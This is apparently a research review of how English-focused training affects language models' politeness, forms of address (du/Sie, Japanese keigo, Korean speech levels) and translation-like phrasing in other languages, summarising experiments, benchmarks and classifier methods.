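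*Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025) comes closer to testing production. The researchers had GPT-4.5 turn English emails into Japanese, with and without instructions about the Japanese reader, and coded the results by hand for formality, directness and softening. This can show how far the model departs from English wording. But the English email already determines what to ask for and partly how, so it would be a better test of the model's own habits to have it write requests in Japanese from a description of the situation.

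None of these studies isolates the effect of English post-training on indirect requests or refusals in another language. Yu and colleagues compared base models with their tuned versions, but in English, and their data doesn't separate indirect speech from irony or humour. The nearest Korean comparison is between Solar and T3Q-ko-solar, a further tuned version whose full name suggests that its developer used DPO. Koo and colleagues found that T3Q-ko-solar scored 5.6 points lower than Solar on direct items and 4.7 points lower on indirect ones, so it got worse at the whole test rather than at indirect items in particular. T3Q-ko-solar also ranked first on a leaderboard of Korean benchmarks, so its tuning was probably not English-only.

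The Korean pairs would suit a before-and-after test of English tuning. If the tuning taught a model to use context, its scores should rise on the indirect items without falling on the direct ones. If it only made the model more likely to interpret everything as a hint, the indirect scores would rise and the direct scores would fall.

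## Do models choose the right form of address and level of politeness?

Form of address is the clearest test of whether English norms carry over, because English grammar rarely requires a choice between formal and informal forms. An English preference pair can reward a model for understanding a hint or a negation, but not for choosing the formal German *Sie* over the informal *du*, or a humble Japanese verb over a plain one.

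There appears to be no controlled test of how chat assistants choose between *du* and *Sie* in German. The evidence is better for Japanese, where assistants usually produce polite verb endings without being told to but make more mistakes about whose actions to honour. One assistant adapted names and thanks to Japanese custom only when the prompt mentioned a Japanese reader. No study of these choices compares a model before and after English-only tuning.

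### One "you" for everybody

Among the languages that assistants mostly serve, English is unusual in having a single "you". *MASSIVE* (2022), a collection of requests to virtual assistants in 51 languages, sorts the languages by how their pronouns mark politeness. A reference atlas had data on 40 of them. Of these, 21 have a familiar and a formal "you", as German does, eight have more than two levels, and in seven, polite speakers leave the pronoun out. That leaves four, including English. (Worldwide, a single "you" is common, but mostly in languages with far fewer speakers.)

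A German writer has to choose between *du* and *Sie* forms for every "you", "your" and matching verb. English speakers make a similar choice when they use names, since "Dear John" and "Dear Professor Smith" imply different relationships. But a name usually comes up once, at the top of a letter, and most chat prompts don't contain one.

An imported English norm could favour either German pronoun. American first-name informality suggests *du*, while a model that learned German partly from translated business English might default to *Sie*. English speakers use "you" for everybody, so the clearest sign of import would be a model that varies its pronoun less from one reader to the next, whichever pronoun it uses more.

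### Base models follow the prompt

In *In What Languages are Generative Language Models the Most Formal?*, Ersoy, Vizcarra and colleagues (2023) studied the formality of two early families of multilingual base models, XGLM and BLOOM, which provides a baseline for judging what post-training changes. They collected 300 continuations per language from each of four models. A third of the prompts were neutral openings of up to three words, such as Spanish *Por la* ("for the"), and the rest were cut-off sentences from formal or informal sources. For each language, one native or proficient speaker labelled every continuation without seeing the prompt.

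The study also covered Arabic and Bengali, but not German or Japanese. French and Spanish are the closest to German, which also has a familiar and a formal "you". The ranges below run from the lowest to the highest result among the four models.

| | Neutral prompt: formal minus informal | Formal prompt: stayed formal | Informal prompt: stayed informal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −13 to +14 points | 28–34% | 85–94% |
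| French | −1 to +41 points | 26–54% | 60–82% |
| Spanish | +45 to +79 points | 78–87% | 76–97% |

The models' level of formality varied by language. After neutral prompts, their Spanish was mostly formal because they tended to write in the style of a news report or Wikipedia article. The French figures partly reflect the labels, since Ersoy and colleagues counted everyday French as informal and reserved "formal" for the style of legal documents and literature. A text can be formal without addressing anybody, so these numbers don't show how often the models wrote *usted* rather than *tú*.

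The more useful finding is that the prompt strongly affected the result, especially in Spanish. If the sample exchanges in a German base model's prompt all use *Sie*, the model will probably use *Sie* too. English tuning that weakens their effect could then look like a drift towards *du*.

Ersoy and colleagues suggested measuring how reinforcement learning from human feedback affects formality. Kou and colleagues have since done a similar study in English and found that post-training made models less likely to write casually to a casual user. The same effect would matter more in German, because a model that used one register for everyone would address some users with the wrong pronoun.

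### The missing German test

Nobody seems to have published a controlled test of which pronoun German-speaking assistants use by default, whether they match the user's, or whether they keep to one throughout a long conversation. The closest thing is a student project from the University of Koblenz, a set of slides titled *Höflichkeitskonzepte bei ChatGPT* ("Concepts of politeness in ChatGPT"; Commotio, Schilcher and Schwarz, 2024). It compared ChatGPT with and without an assigned role, once with a heartbroken user and once with a user planning a party for a work anniversary.

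ChatGPT's form of address depended on its assigned role. As a psychotherapist it used *Sie*, and as the user's husband it said *Schatz* ("darling"), so it could adapt when the prompt specified a relationship. The slides quote replies with both *du* and *Sie* but don't count them, and two conversations per condition would be too few for a count to mean much. The students also noticed list-like replies with no personal pronouns, which avoid the choice between *du* and *Sie*.

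Commotio and colleagues link ChatGPT's friendly, encouraging manner to "American politeness", which fits the import hypothesis, but they had no German or American conversations to compare with ChatGPT's. The link is also not straightforward, since Zhao and Hawkins found that models writing in English rely more on distancing politeness than people do.

*GRUFF* (2026), a German benchmark, checks whether a model refers to somebody with the right third-person pronoun. For example, a sentence introduces a vet as *der Tierarzt* and *er* ("he"), up to five sentences about another person follow, and the model then has to use the right pronoun for the vet. Neither GRUFF nor the other existing German benchmarks test the choice between *du* and *Sie*, though GRUFF's design could easily be adapted to do so.

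A test of a model's default form of address would use questions that don't address the assistant, such as *Wie entkalkt man einen Wasserkocher?* ("how does one descale a kettle?"). Replies could contain *du*, *Sie* or neither. To test whether the model matches the user's form of address, the same question could begin with the informal *Kannst du mir sagen* or the formal *Können Sie mir sagen* (both "can you tell me").

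It is less clear which form an assistant should use in German. In *Duzen oder siezen, loben oder schimpfen?* (2024), a survey by the German digital industry association Bitkom, 46% of Germans had used an AI such as ChatGPT, and 99% of those users said *du* to it. An assistant that matched its users would therefore say *du* to nearly everyone. But people don't always want to be addressed with the form they use. According to Helmbrecht's *Datapoint German / Politeness Distinctions in Pronouns*, adults say *du* to children they aren't related to and expect *Sie* in return. Some users may think of a chatbot in a similar way. If a model says *du* more often after English tuning, that could be American informality, or it could bring the model closer to how its German users already address it.

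Messages written for the user to send to someone else avoid this problem. A note to a landlord about a broken heater should normally use *Sie*, and a note to a flatmate should use *du*, however the user addresses the assistant. The relevant measure is the difference in how often the model uses *Sie* in the two notes, as these invented figures show.

| | *Sie* in notes to a landlord | *Sie* in notes to a flatmate | Gap |
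|---|---|---|---|
| Before English tuning | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| After, if ability transfers | 95% | 15% | 80 points |
| After, if the model imports the single English "you" | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| After, if only the default shifts | 60% | 20% | 40 points |

A smaller gap could also mean that the model had become worse at German. Researchers can test this by asking it which pronoun a note to a landlord needs. If it answers correctly but still uses *du* when writing the note, it hasn't lost the rule.

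Machine translation researchers have already worked out how to build such items. *When a Good Translation is Wrong in Context* (2019) tests whether systems translating into Russian keep to one level of politeness. The researchers changed only the formality of correct translations, by switching the pronouns, the possessives and the verbs that agree with them. They discarded examples in which a word like "sir", "officer", "mom" or "dude" settled which form was right, because they were testing only consistency. A test of whether a model chooses the right form would need those examples.

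*DiaBLa* (2019), a collection of conversations that people held in English and French through machine translation, measures consistency by counting how often a system switched between *tu* and *vous* from one sentence to the next. After a sentence with *tu*, a system that translated each sentence separately switched to *vous* in 31 of 80 cases. A system that also took the previous sentence into account did so in 23 of 78. The counts are too small to show firmly which system was better, but French speakers noticed the switching and often complained about it. Today's assistants should be far more consistent because they see the whole conversation, but it is an open question whether they still are after fifty turns.

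### Knowing the Japanese forms

Japanese researchers have studied honorifics much more closely. *Analyzing Syntactic Generalization Capacity of Pre-trained Language Models on Japanese Honorific Conversion* (Sekizawa and Yanaka, 2023) reports an early experiment in which a model received a sentence to rewrite and a description of who ranks above whom. If the speaker should honour Tanaka, for example, the model had to change the plain verb in "Tanaka met him" to an honorific one. If the people were on casual terms, the model had to leave the sentence unchanged.

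An instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 got 21% of simple sentences right. In almost all cases it only changed the plain ending *-suru* to the polite *-shimasu* instead of using an honorific or humble verb. This was partly because the prompt asked for a "proper honorific sentence", and many people would count *-shimasu* as one. The original GPT-3, fine-tuned on 273 examples, got 99% of them right. That so few examples were enough suggests the model had already learned much of what it needed in pretraining, although the tests used the same sentence templates and vocabulary as the fine-tuning examples.

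The fine-tuned model's score fell to between 23% and 45% on more complicated sentences. In one, Takahashi is quoted directly as saying that Kimura is going home. The person quoting Takahashi has to honour Kimura, but Takahashi ranks above Kimura and doesn't, so the quoted verb should be plain. The model used the honorific verb anyway, applying the respect due to Kimura without accounting for who was talking.

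Later models also make mistakes about whose point of view applies. Li Yao (2025), in *大语言模型的日语敬语使用能力研究* ("A study of large language models' ability to use Japanese honorifics"), gave 50 questions to DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o and ELYZA, a model built for Japanese. Twenty questions asked whether an honorific was correct, twenty asked for the right speech level in a dialogue, and ten asked why a speaker switches level. Each model took the test 30 times in April 2025. Here are the overall scores and some individual questions.

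| | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4o | ELYZA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score out of 100 | 87.3 | 84.0 | 74.7 |
| Notices that a question to a teacher needs an honorific verb | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Has a professor's wife use a humble verb for him on the phone | 100% | 53% | 3% |
| Notices that a speaker shouldn't honour their own father (newspaper question) | 80% | 10% | 100% |
| Has one colleague address another politely in a board meeting | 47% | 13% | 3% |

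Keigo is hard partly because the right verb for a person depends on who is speaking and to whom. When a student phones to ask whether a professor is in, the student has to use honorific language for him, but the professor's wife has to use the humble *orimasu* because she is speaking about her own family to an outsider. GPT-4o often had her say the honorific *irasshaimasu* instead. It also accepted an honorific verb in a sentence where a speaker tells an acquaintance that his own father reads the paper every morning.

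These mistakes don't look like English habits. English has no honorific verbs, so an English norm would, if anything, lead a model to use plain ones. More likely, GPT-4o had learned only part of a Japanese rule and used honorific verbs for people of high standing, regardless of whether they belonged to the speaker's own group. The mistake in the board meeting went the other way, towards casual speech, even though the colleague's reply directly underneath was polite.

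Li does suspect that DeepSeek carried over one habit from Chinese. In more than half of its runs, DeepSeek had a young woman call a policeman *ojisan* ("uncle") when she asked him for directions. Chinese speakers commonly use kinship terms for strangers, but the Japanese word can sound rude here. The explanation is plausible because DeepSeek's models learn from a lot of Chinese text. But on a nearly identical question about a road worker, DeepSeek avoided *ojisan* every time, while GPT-4o and ELYZA used it in some of their wrong answers. The policeman question alone isn't enough to show that the habit came from Chinese.

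The test mostly measures recognition rather than writing. Li drew the questions from problems that learners of Japanese have and gives no scores for native speakers, so it is hard to know how close a score of 87 is to what a Japanese adult would get. The missing comparison matters for the finer points, because native speakers also disagree about some honorifics.

### Telling the model who the reader is

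*Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* separates what a model can do from what it does by default. Americans at a large technology company wrote five fictional e-mails to a supervisor: a request, a refusal, a disagreement, an apology and a thank-you. GPT-4.5 translated each into Japanese with three different prompts. The first only asked for a translation. The second described the sender as an American subordinate and the reader as a Japanese supervisor, and asked for a respectful tone. The third added an explanation of Japanese business etiquette.

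| | Translation only | Japanese supervisor mentioned | Etiquette explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's name | First name with *-san* or *-sama* | Family name with *-san* or *-sama* | Family name with job title |
| Pronouns such as "I" | Almost gone | Almost gone, except in the apology | Almost gone, except in the apology |
| Thanks in advance for agreeing | Kept | Gone | Gone |
| Intensified apologies and thanks | Some | More | Most |
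| Directness | Little change | Little change | Little change |

Even in its plain translations, GPT-4.5 adapted the grammar to Japanese, dropping most pronouns and using honorific constructions to soften requests. But the translations kept American social conventions until the prompt mentioned a Japanese reader. In fluent, polite Japanese, they addressed a supervisor by first name and thanked them in advance, both of which are ordinary in American e-mails.

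The middle column is the most informative. Its prompt didn't mention family names or thanking in advance, yet GPT-4.5 changed both, so it must have already learned something about Japanese office e-mails. The job titles in the last column are weaker evidence, because that prompt included an instruction to use them. It also included a statement that Japanese communication is often indirect, but this had hardly any effect, perhaps because the model was translating. "I'm writing to request a two-day extension" is hard to turn into a hint without changing what the sender wrote.

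Keeping the first names isn't clearly a mistake, either. The simplest prompt didn't specify that the supervisor was Japanese, and a translator might well keep first names in a message between two Americans. The result shows only that GPT-4.5 stayed close to the source by default.

More adaptation wasn't always better. In the request for an extension, the American sender blamed a dashboard that hadn't been updated. The Japanese version produced with the most instruction added *watashi no kakunin-busoku* ("my failure to check properly"), a conventional way to sound humble that also makes the sender admit a fault the original didn't mention.

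These findings come from one model's fifteen translations of five e-mails. The model translated each e-mail once per prompt, so a single unusual translation could change the pattern for a feature. One Japanese research assistant coded the translations and discussed difficult cases with the lead researcher. The shift from first names to family names is large and easy to see, but confirming the smaller differences would require many more e-mails.

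In *JaSocial*, Liu, Ishigaki and colleagues (2025) selected 1,200 Japanese e-mails for a larger test, 200 for each of six relationships, such as student to professor, boss to subordinate or student to friend. Each sentence has labels for what it does (apologise, request, thank and so on) and how polite it is. They plan to learn what is typical of each relationship and score a model's e-mail by how closely it matches. For example, if four out of ten sentences in a generated e-mail express thanks, the further this 40% is from the usual share, the lower the score.

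This would test writing rather than recognition, with e-mails originally written in Japanese as the comparison. But Liu and colleagues report no results for any model and leave building and testing the classifiers to future work. The score could also miss errors, because an e-mail with a typical mix of thanks, apologies and honorifics could still honour the wrong person.

*DP理论在大语言模型产出会话礼貌测评中的应用* ("Applying discourse politeness theory to conversations produced by large language models"), by Wu Yuxin and Wang Jiahong (2025), compares a small sample of free conversation by GPT-4o with real speech. The real speech comes from recordings of 13 phone calls between Japanese women who were close friends, in which one asks for a favour and the other turns her down. The researchers then had GPT-4o play both parts, using voice mode on two devices, and recorded 13 calls in which one student asks another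 to take her place in an experiment.

GPT-4o mostly used the plain forms that suit friends, and the steps in its calls came in an order close to that of the human calls. The content differed more. Every GPT-4o caller thanked her friend, compared with 8 of the 13 women. Nine of the women added details after making the request, and nine changed the subject after the refusal, for instance by asking whether the friend was going to club practice the next day. Only three GPT-4o callers added details, and only one changed the subject.

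Instead, the GPT-4o calls end in encouragement. In one, after refusing, the friend offers to help in some other way, says she is rooting for the caller and tells her to rely on her any time. The caller thanks her and says how reassuring that is. The verb forms are right for two Japanese friends, but to an English-speaking reader the rest sounds a lot like an assistant closing a chat.

The study can't show whether this pattern comes from English, because it had no English calls for comparison. Its instructions also told GPT-4o to pay attention to politeness strategies, which may have encouraged the thanks. Wu and Wang tested 14 kinds of step, so the differences in thanks and added details could be due to chance, though chance is a less likely explanation for the missing small talk. They conclude that the GPT-4o calls are less polite than the human ones, but they base this on their theory,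 which treats departures from the usual pattern as noticeable, and didn't ask any Japanese listeners.

### When the user is rude

A user's politeness can also affect the substance of an answer. In *プロンプトの丁寧さと大規模言語モデルの性能の関係検証* ("Testing the relationship between prompt politeness and the performance of large language models"), Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave models multiple-choice exam questions in English, Chinese and Japanese. They worded the instruction at eight levels of politeness, from very deferential to abusive.

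The effect of politeness depended on the model as much as on the language. In English, Llama 2 70B's score fell from 55% with the most polite wording to 28% with the rudest. GPT-4 stayed between 74% and 79% in English and between 71% and 74% in Japanese. Abusive instructions lowered every model's Japanese score, but otherwise less polite instructions tended to do slightly better than very polite ones. GPT-3.5 scored highest in Japanese at the second-rudest level.

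Yin and colleagues suggest that the Japanese model Swallow may have done best with two wordings because they are common in Japanese tests, which don't use elaborately polite requests. A model could therefore do better with a blunt instruction because the wording is familiar, not because of how polite it is. The rudest prompts also contained insults and threats, and the scoring counted refusals as mistakes, so part of the drop in scores may have nothing to do with ability.

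*No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with five kinds of polite and impolite prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish. Five models produced 22,500 replies to its collection of prompts, PLUM. Polite prompts improved average quality by up to 11%, but the best style was courteous or direct in English, deferential and indirect in Hindi, and assertive in Spanish. The models don't seem to respond to politeness in Hindi and Spanish the way they do in English. It is unclear whether the differences reflect Hindi and Spanish manners or just the kinds of text in which good answers appear.

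Neither study recorded whether the replies were polite in return. Both studies complicate a German test of whether models match the user's form of address, because changing *du* to *Sie* in a prompt might change the quality of the answer as well as its pronoun. A judge that scores overall quality could not separate the two effects.

### Judges that can't hear the difference

Research on Korean shows that automatic judges have a more basic problem with politeness. *LoCar* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested in-car assistants, for which a manufacturer may want one consistent way of speaking. It used three Korean speech levels: the casual *hae*, the polite *haeyo* and the more formal *hapsyo*. Like Japanese levels, they appear mainly in sentence endings.

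When language models judged whether a reply kept to the required speech level, they agreed with human annotators 69% of the time. They often confused *haeyo* with *hapsyo*, which are both polite. Jeong and colleagues then added a program that splits each reply into sentences and checks their endings. If any ending belongs to the wrong level, the reply fails; otherwise, it goes on to the model judge. Agreement rose to 94%.

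The size of the improvement depended on the judge. For *hapsyo*, the check raised agreement by 52 percentage points for GPT-5 mini, 19 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9 for DeepSeek V3.1. Yet the researchers chose GPT-5 mini as one of their three final judges because it agreed well with people across 13 measures. A judge can therefore rate helpfulness well and still miss a speech level that Korean annotators identified with little trouble.

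A win rate from a judge that can't reliably distinguish *haeyo* from *hapsyo* is weak evidence of whether a model chooses well between them. The models that Jeong and colleagues tested also frequently mixed up the two polite forms, even when the prompt specified the level.

German would need a different but simple check. The familiar *du*, *dir* and *dein* are easy to find, and so are the formal *Ihnen* and *Ihr* when they are capitalized in the middle of a sentence. *Sie* is ambiguous at the start of a sentence, where it can also mean "she" or "they". Commands are clear, since *öffne* ("open") is familiar and *öffnen Sie* is formal.

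A check of this kind can only show which form a model used, not whether that form was appropriate. *LoCar* assigned the level of formality at random for each question and stated it in the prompt, so the models never had to work out how formal to be. A German reply could pass every check for consistent *Sie* and still be wrong if the message was for a flatmate.

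## Do replies in other languages read like translations from English?

A German reply can use *Sie* correctly throughout and still read like a translation from English. Linguists have methods for detecting this in translated books and speeches, and researchers now apply them to text that language models write directly in German, French or Chinese. These studies find traces of translation, though native readers may miss them. The most likely source is translated text in the training data, while training on English itself seems to do much less harm. Most of the traces are in vocabulary and grammar, so they provide little evidence about politeness.

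### What gives a translation away

The Swedish linguist Martin Gellerstam introduced the term translationese in 1986, in a study of Swedish novels translated from English. Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann (2026), in *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation*, give a classic example. Translators are inclined to render "A silly thing happened" as *en fånig sak hände*, where Swedish writers prefer *något fånigt hände* ("something silly happened"). Both are acceptable Swedish, and the first suggests a translation only because translators use such phrases more often than other Swedish writers do.

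Other traces come from the act of translating rather than from English. Translators tend to write more simply, explicitly and conventionally than original authors, whatever the source language, so text can look translated without looking English.

A classifier finds such traces by counting. Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, used a support vector machine, which learns a weight for each feature of a text and adds up the results:

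score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + b

Each f is a feature, each w is its weight, and b is a constant. A positive score means "translated". The features include the frequency of each function word (such as "the" or "of"), sequences of parts of speech, sentence length and variety of vocabulary. Valentini and colleagues left out the meaning of the text so that the classifier couldn't rely on the topic.

In German, the word *auch* ("also") has the largest weight, at −0.327, while *äußerst* ("extremely") has a weight of +0.200. If a text scores one unit above average on both, together they move its score by −0.127, slightly towards original German. Neither word is conclusive alone, but thousands of such weak clues can separate original from translated German almost perfectly.

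### German that a classifier takes for a translation

For German, Valentini and colleagues trained the classifier on speeches from the European Parliament. Half were originally in German, and the other half were human translations from English. The classifier was right 99.8% of the time on speeches not used in training.

They then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B the first sentence of a speech and had them continue it in German, in the same style. The classifier counted 60.2% of Gemini's 800 texts and 37.6% of Llama's as translations. In Spanish, the figures were 56.6% and 34.7%.

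Models' writing might resemble translation in any language, so the researchers added comparisons. The models also wrote in English, and a separate English classifier scored the results. Google Translate translated those texts into the other languages. Google Translate, Gemini and Llama also each translated speeches by English speakers. The German classifier recognised every speech that Gemini or Llama had translated, even though it had trained only on human translations.

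The English classifier also flagged some of the models' English as translated. This may have been noise in the data, because it almost disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment using only speeches by confirmed native speakers. On that filtered data, the models' German was still flagged 18 to 26 percentage points more often than their English, but 60.2% is probably too high an estimate of how much of Gemini's German resembles translation. For comparison, the German classifier trained on the filtered data flagged 76% of the speeches translated by Gemini and 61% of those translated by Llama.

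The prompts may also have made the replies sound translated, since the models had to continue a translated sentence "in the same style." The opening sentences came from English speeches, and the researchers used Google Translate on the prompts. Native German speakers then rewrote the instructions in their own words, but apparently not the opening sentences.

The models mostly avoided rare words that give away a translation, such as *äußerst*, but their use of *auch* was closer to that of translators. *Auch* is the nearest this study comes to conversational habits, because besides meaning "also" it can be a particle, like *mal* and *doch*, that Germans use to soften or colour what they say. However, the classifier doesn't separate these uses, and in a parliamentary speech *auch* usually just means "also".

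Valentini and colleagues suggest that preference tuning has removed the oddities people notice but not the unusual frequencies that they miss. That would fit the judgments of their German annotator, a native speaker and one of the researchers, who read single sentences without knowing their origin. The annotator marked none of the sampled Gemini sentences as translated, compared with 37.5% of the Llama sentences, including some that the annotator thought could be either translated or machine-generated.

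The sample had only 60 German sentences across all conditions, so probably about seven came from Gemini. Even if a quarter of Gemini's sentences sounded translated, a sample of seven would contain none of them about 13% of the time. The annotator also had a harder task than the classifier, which could count words over about 2,000 tokens. Since the study included no base models, it can't show whether preference tuning removed anything.

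### Measuring an English accent

Guo and colleagues, who likened models to English speakers with an accent, asked six small open models to describe 3,722 popular Wikipedia entries in English, Chinese and French. They then compared the models' vocabulary and syntax, separately, with those of Wikipedia's contributors in each language.

For vocabulary they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of word frequencies are:

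JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

P is the set of word frequencies in human text, Q is the set in the model's text, and M is the average of the two. KL(P, M) is the sum of P(w) × log₂(P(w) / M(w)) over all words w. It is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the texts share no words.

Suppose German had only two words, *aber* and *jedoch*, both meaning "but". People use *aber* 80% of the time (distribution P) and a model uses it 40% of the time (Q), so their average, M, is 60% *aber* and 40% *jedoch*. KL(P, M) is 0.132 and KL(Q, M) is 0.117. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average of the two, about 0.125, or 12.5%. Each *jedoch* is fine on its own, but the model uses the word three times as often as people do.

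For syntax, a program draws each sentence as a tree that links every word to the word it depends on. Each word starts with its part of speech as a label. The method then twice expands each label to include the labels of the neighbouring words, so that it describes a small piece of sentence structure. Two sentences are similar if they share many labels. The divergence between human and model text is:

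(average similarity among human sentences) + (average similarity among model sentences) − 2 × (average similarity between the two groups)

With averages of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, for example, it would be 0.1, or 10%.

These are the results for three of the models, in percent. The human rows compare one set of human texts with another, because two groups of people never write exactly alike.

| | English | Chinese | French |
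|---|---|---|---|
| **Vocabulary** | | | |
| Human | 23.1 | 25.9 | 24.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.8 | 33.3 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2 7B | 25.3 | 37.1 | 31.2 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 23.3 | 39.0 | 28.7 |
| **Syntax** | | | |
| Human | 3.5 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8 | 10.3 | 11.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 13.7 | 20.7 | 12.1 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 13.6 | 17.3 | 12.7 |

The vocabulary of all six models differed more from human writing in Chinese and French than in English, even after allowing for the differences between human texts.

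The syntax results don't show whether models write Chinese with an English accent. Llama 3.1 scored 10.3 in Chinese and 16.8 in English, so its syntax was apparently closer to human writing in Chinese. Qwen2 and Mistral had higher scores in Chinese than in English. But Guo and colleagues warn that syntax scores are not directly comparable across languages, because the grammatical scheme analyses some languages in more detail than others. The differences between Chinese and English scores are therefore not evidence for or against an accent. Divergence also measures only distance from human writing, so a model could score high in Chinese without writing like an English speaker.

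Particular grammatical patterns are better evidence. In 40,000 three-word sequences, the pattern in "they were married" (pronoun, auxiliary, verb) occurred 175 times in human English, 10 times in human Chinese and 56 times in Llama 3.1's Chinese. Adjectives joined by "and" occurred 37 times in human English, 4 times in human Chinese and 22 times in Llama's Chinese. Guo and colleagues chose these patterns to illustrate English influence, so the counts don't show how widespread that influence is. On a map of the sentence structures, Llama's Chinese was also nearer to human English than to human Chinese, though such maps can distort distances.

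### Teaching a model to prefer the original

Guo and colleagues also tried to correct the accent with DPO. They started with Chinese instructions and answers that were not translations, and used the original answers as the preferred ones. To make each rejected answer, they had a model translate the original into English and back into Chinese, which kept most of the content but added traces of translation. They dropped pairs whose answers were too different or nearly identical, which left about 10,000 essays and 4,300 answers to questions for training.

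The clearest improvement was in syntax on question answering, where Llama 3.1's divergence fell from 12.2 to 9.4 and Qwen2's from 12.3 to 10.8. The gains on essays were smaller. Vocabulary changed by less than 5% in every case, and the measure varies by about that much between random samples. In one case, vocabulary became slightly less natural. Scores on a Chinese knowledge test held steady, so the models didn't lose ability as their style improved.

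The untuned model ended one essay about a table-tennis contest with a literal Chinese version of "the winner was announced". This is grammatical, but the passive sounds too formal. The tuned model wrote that whoever was fastest won the championship.

The same method might teach a German model which form of address to use. If translating an answer to a friend into English and back changes *du* to *Sie*, the pair would reward the model for keeping *du*. Translated training data is risky because translation loses information, but that loss would be useful here because the model learns to avoid the translated answer. Guo and colleagues tested only Chinese, however, and measured only vocabulary and syntax.

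### Where the traces come from

A model's replies in other languages could read like translations from English because it was pretrained on translated text, was post-trained on translated examples, or processes other languages through English internally. The evidence is strongest for translated post-training examples.

*Lost in Literalism* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied models that were translating rather than writing freely. Three professional translators marked unnatural passages in translations from English into Chinese and from German into English. In more than 40% of GPT-4's translations, they marked over a fifth of the text. Asking GPT-4 for a natural style didn't reliably help, but asking it to polish its own translation cut the share of such translations from 43% to 25%. GPT-4 could evidently write more naturally than it did when asked to translate.

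Li and colleagues suspected that the problem came from the examples used to teach models to translate. The translators checked 500 examples from a widely used training set and found it in 40% of the English–Chinese ones and 34% of the German–English ones. The researchers then had GPT-4 polish the training translations and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the result. The translators gave this model's Chinese output an average rank of 1.4 out of 3, where 1 was best, against 2.3 for a version tuned on the original data. The method also worked from English into German, making the output over a fifth less surprising to a language model, a rough measure of naturalness.

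So the examples influence how literally a model translates. Li and colleagues did not test pretraining or reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't rule those out as other causes. A model that translates too literally may also still write natural German when it isn't translating from English.

Experiments on Swedish and Norwegian come closer to an assistant's ordinary replies, and they separate the effects of training on English from those of training on translated text. Kunz (2026), in *Preferences for Idiomatic Language are Acquired Slowly — and Forgotten Quickly*, tested whether models assigned a higher probability to idiomatic Swedish than to alternatives that sound translated. One pair contrasts *Låt oss ta en titt*, a literal "let us take a look", with *Kom så kollar vi* ("come, then we'll check"). Models pretrained on English and then trained on Swedish became steadily more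 idiomatic, while one trained from scratch on Swedish stopped improving earlier and at a lower level. Tuning on instructions machine-translated from English then quickly weakened the preference for idiomatic Swedish, with only a slight loss in grammar. The English phrasing therefore came from the translated examples, while the ability gained in English pretraining carried over to Swedish.

In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) took a model with extensive Norwegian pretraining, tuned it briefly on 1,000 English examples and then used reinforcement learning on its own Norwegian answers. Five native speakers compared its fluency with that of a version tuned on machine-translated answers. The model trained on its own answers won 67.5% of the comparisons, with ties counting as half.

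The researchers also varied the brief tuning stage and scored the final models with an automatic measure of fluency. One pass through the English examples gave a score of 94.2, and four passes gave 92.8. One pass through the same examples translated into Norwegian gave 91.0. The differences are small, but one pass through the translated data reduced fluency more than four passes through the English data. A commercial assistant is trained on far more English than this, so the effect there could be larger.

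The model that judged the answers during reinforcement learning also hardly affected fluency. Models trained with judges that wrote poor Norwegian still became fluent, because the models learned only from their own sentences. A judge could still favour translated text when given a choice. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* that GPT-4o often preferred machine-translated text to human writing in languages with little data. The bias was minimal in languages with plenty of data, so it probably explains little in German or Japanese.

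Comparisons of finished models before and after post-training show mixed results. Kunz and colleagues tested eight models on 600 lines from film subtitles, each with a machine translation and a more idiomatic human one. Post-training made six of the eight more likely to prefer the idiomatic version. On pairs from a book about English influence on Swedish, it made six of the eight less likely to prefer the idiomatic version. Gemma 3 12B, for instance, preferred the idiomatic version in 55% of the subtitle pairs before post-training and 58% after, but fell from 71% to 60% on the book pairs. Llama 3 8B, whose chat version Meta intended for use in English, gained about two points on both. The models' post-training data differed, and a two-point gain is small for sets of this size, but English-centric post-training doesn't seem to push every model towards translated phrasing.

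Pretraining can also make replies read like translations. In *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, Kunz (2026) trained small models from scratch on English text that another model had translated from 24 languages. All of them predicted original English less well than a model trained on original English did. Models with similar source languages were also better at predicting each other's text. A model can therefore learn translation-like patterns from its data alone, without translating internally. Since much of the web is machine-translated, large models have probably learned some of these patterns this way.

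Internal processing through English is the hardest explanation to test, because it would leave the same traces as translated training data. If it were the main cause, those traces might be more common in languages the model knows less well, but Valentini and colleagues found lower rates of them in Greek and Pashto than in German and Spanish. They suggest this is because models see less translated text in Greek and Pashto. Kunz, however, cites research that machine-translated text makes up a larger share of the web in smaller languages.

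The difference may partly come from the tests. Greek and Pashto have very flexible word order, which might make traces of English harder to detect. The Pashto classifier was also less accurate, at 87.5%, and was trained on Wikipedia articles, some of which may themselves be translations. The low rates are therefore weak evidence against internal processing, and they don't show that models write better Pashto than German.

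English in the prompt affects how models write in other languages. In Guo and colleagues' study, models wrote less natural Chinese when the instructions were in English, though the French results were mixed. The Swedish models also chose literal phrasing more often when given the English original. A developer who adds hidden English instructions to a German assistant might therefore make its German slightly less natural, however it was trained.

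### Natural sentences can be rude

None of these measures accounts for who is speaking to whom, so a model could write replies that never read like translations and still choose the wrong form of address. *Mach mal das Fenster zu* ("just shut the window") is idiomatic German that no classifier should mistake for a translation, but it is rude to a stranger. *Würde es dir etwas ausmachen, das Fenster zu schließen?* ("would you mind closing the window?") sounds like English, but a friend would at worst find it stiff.

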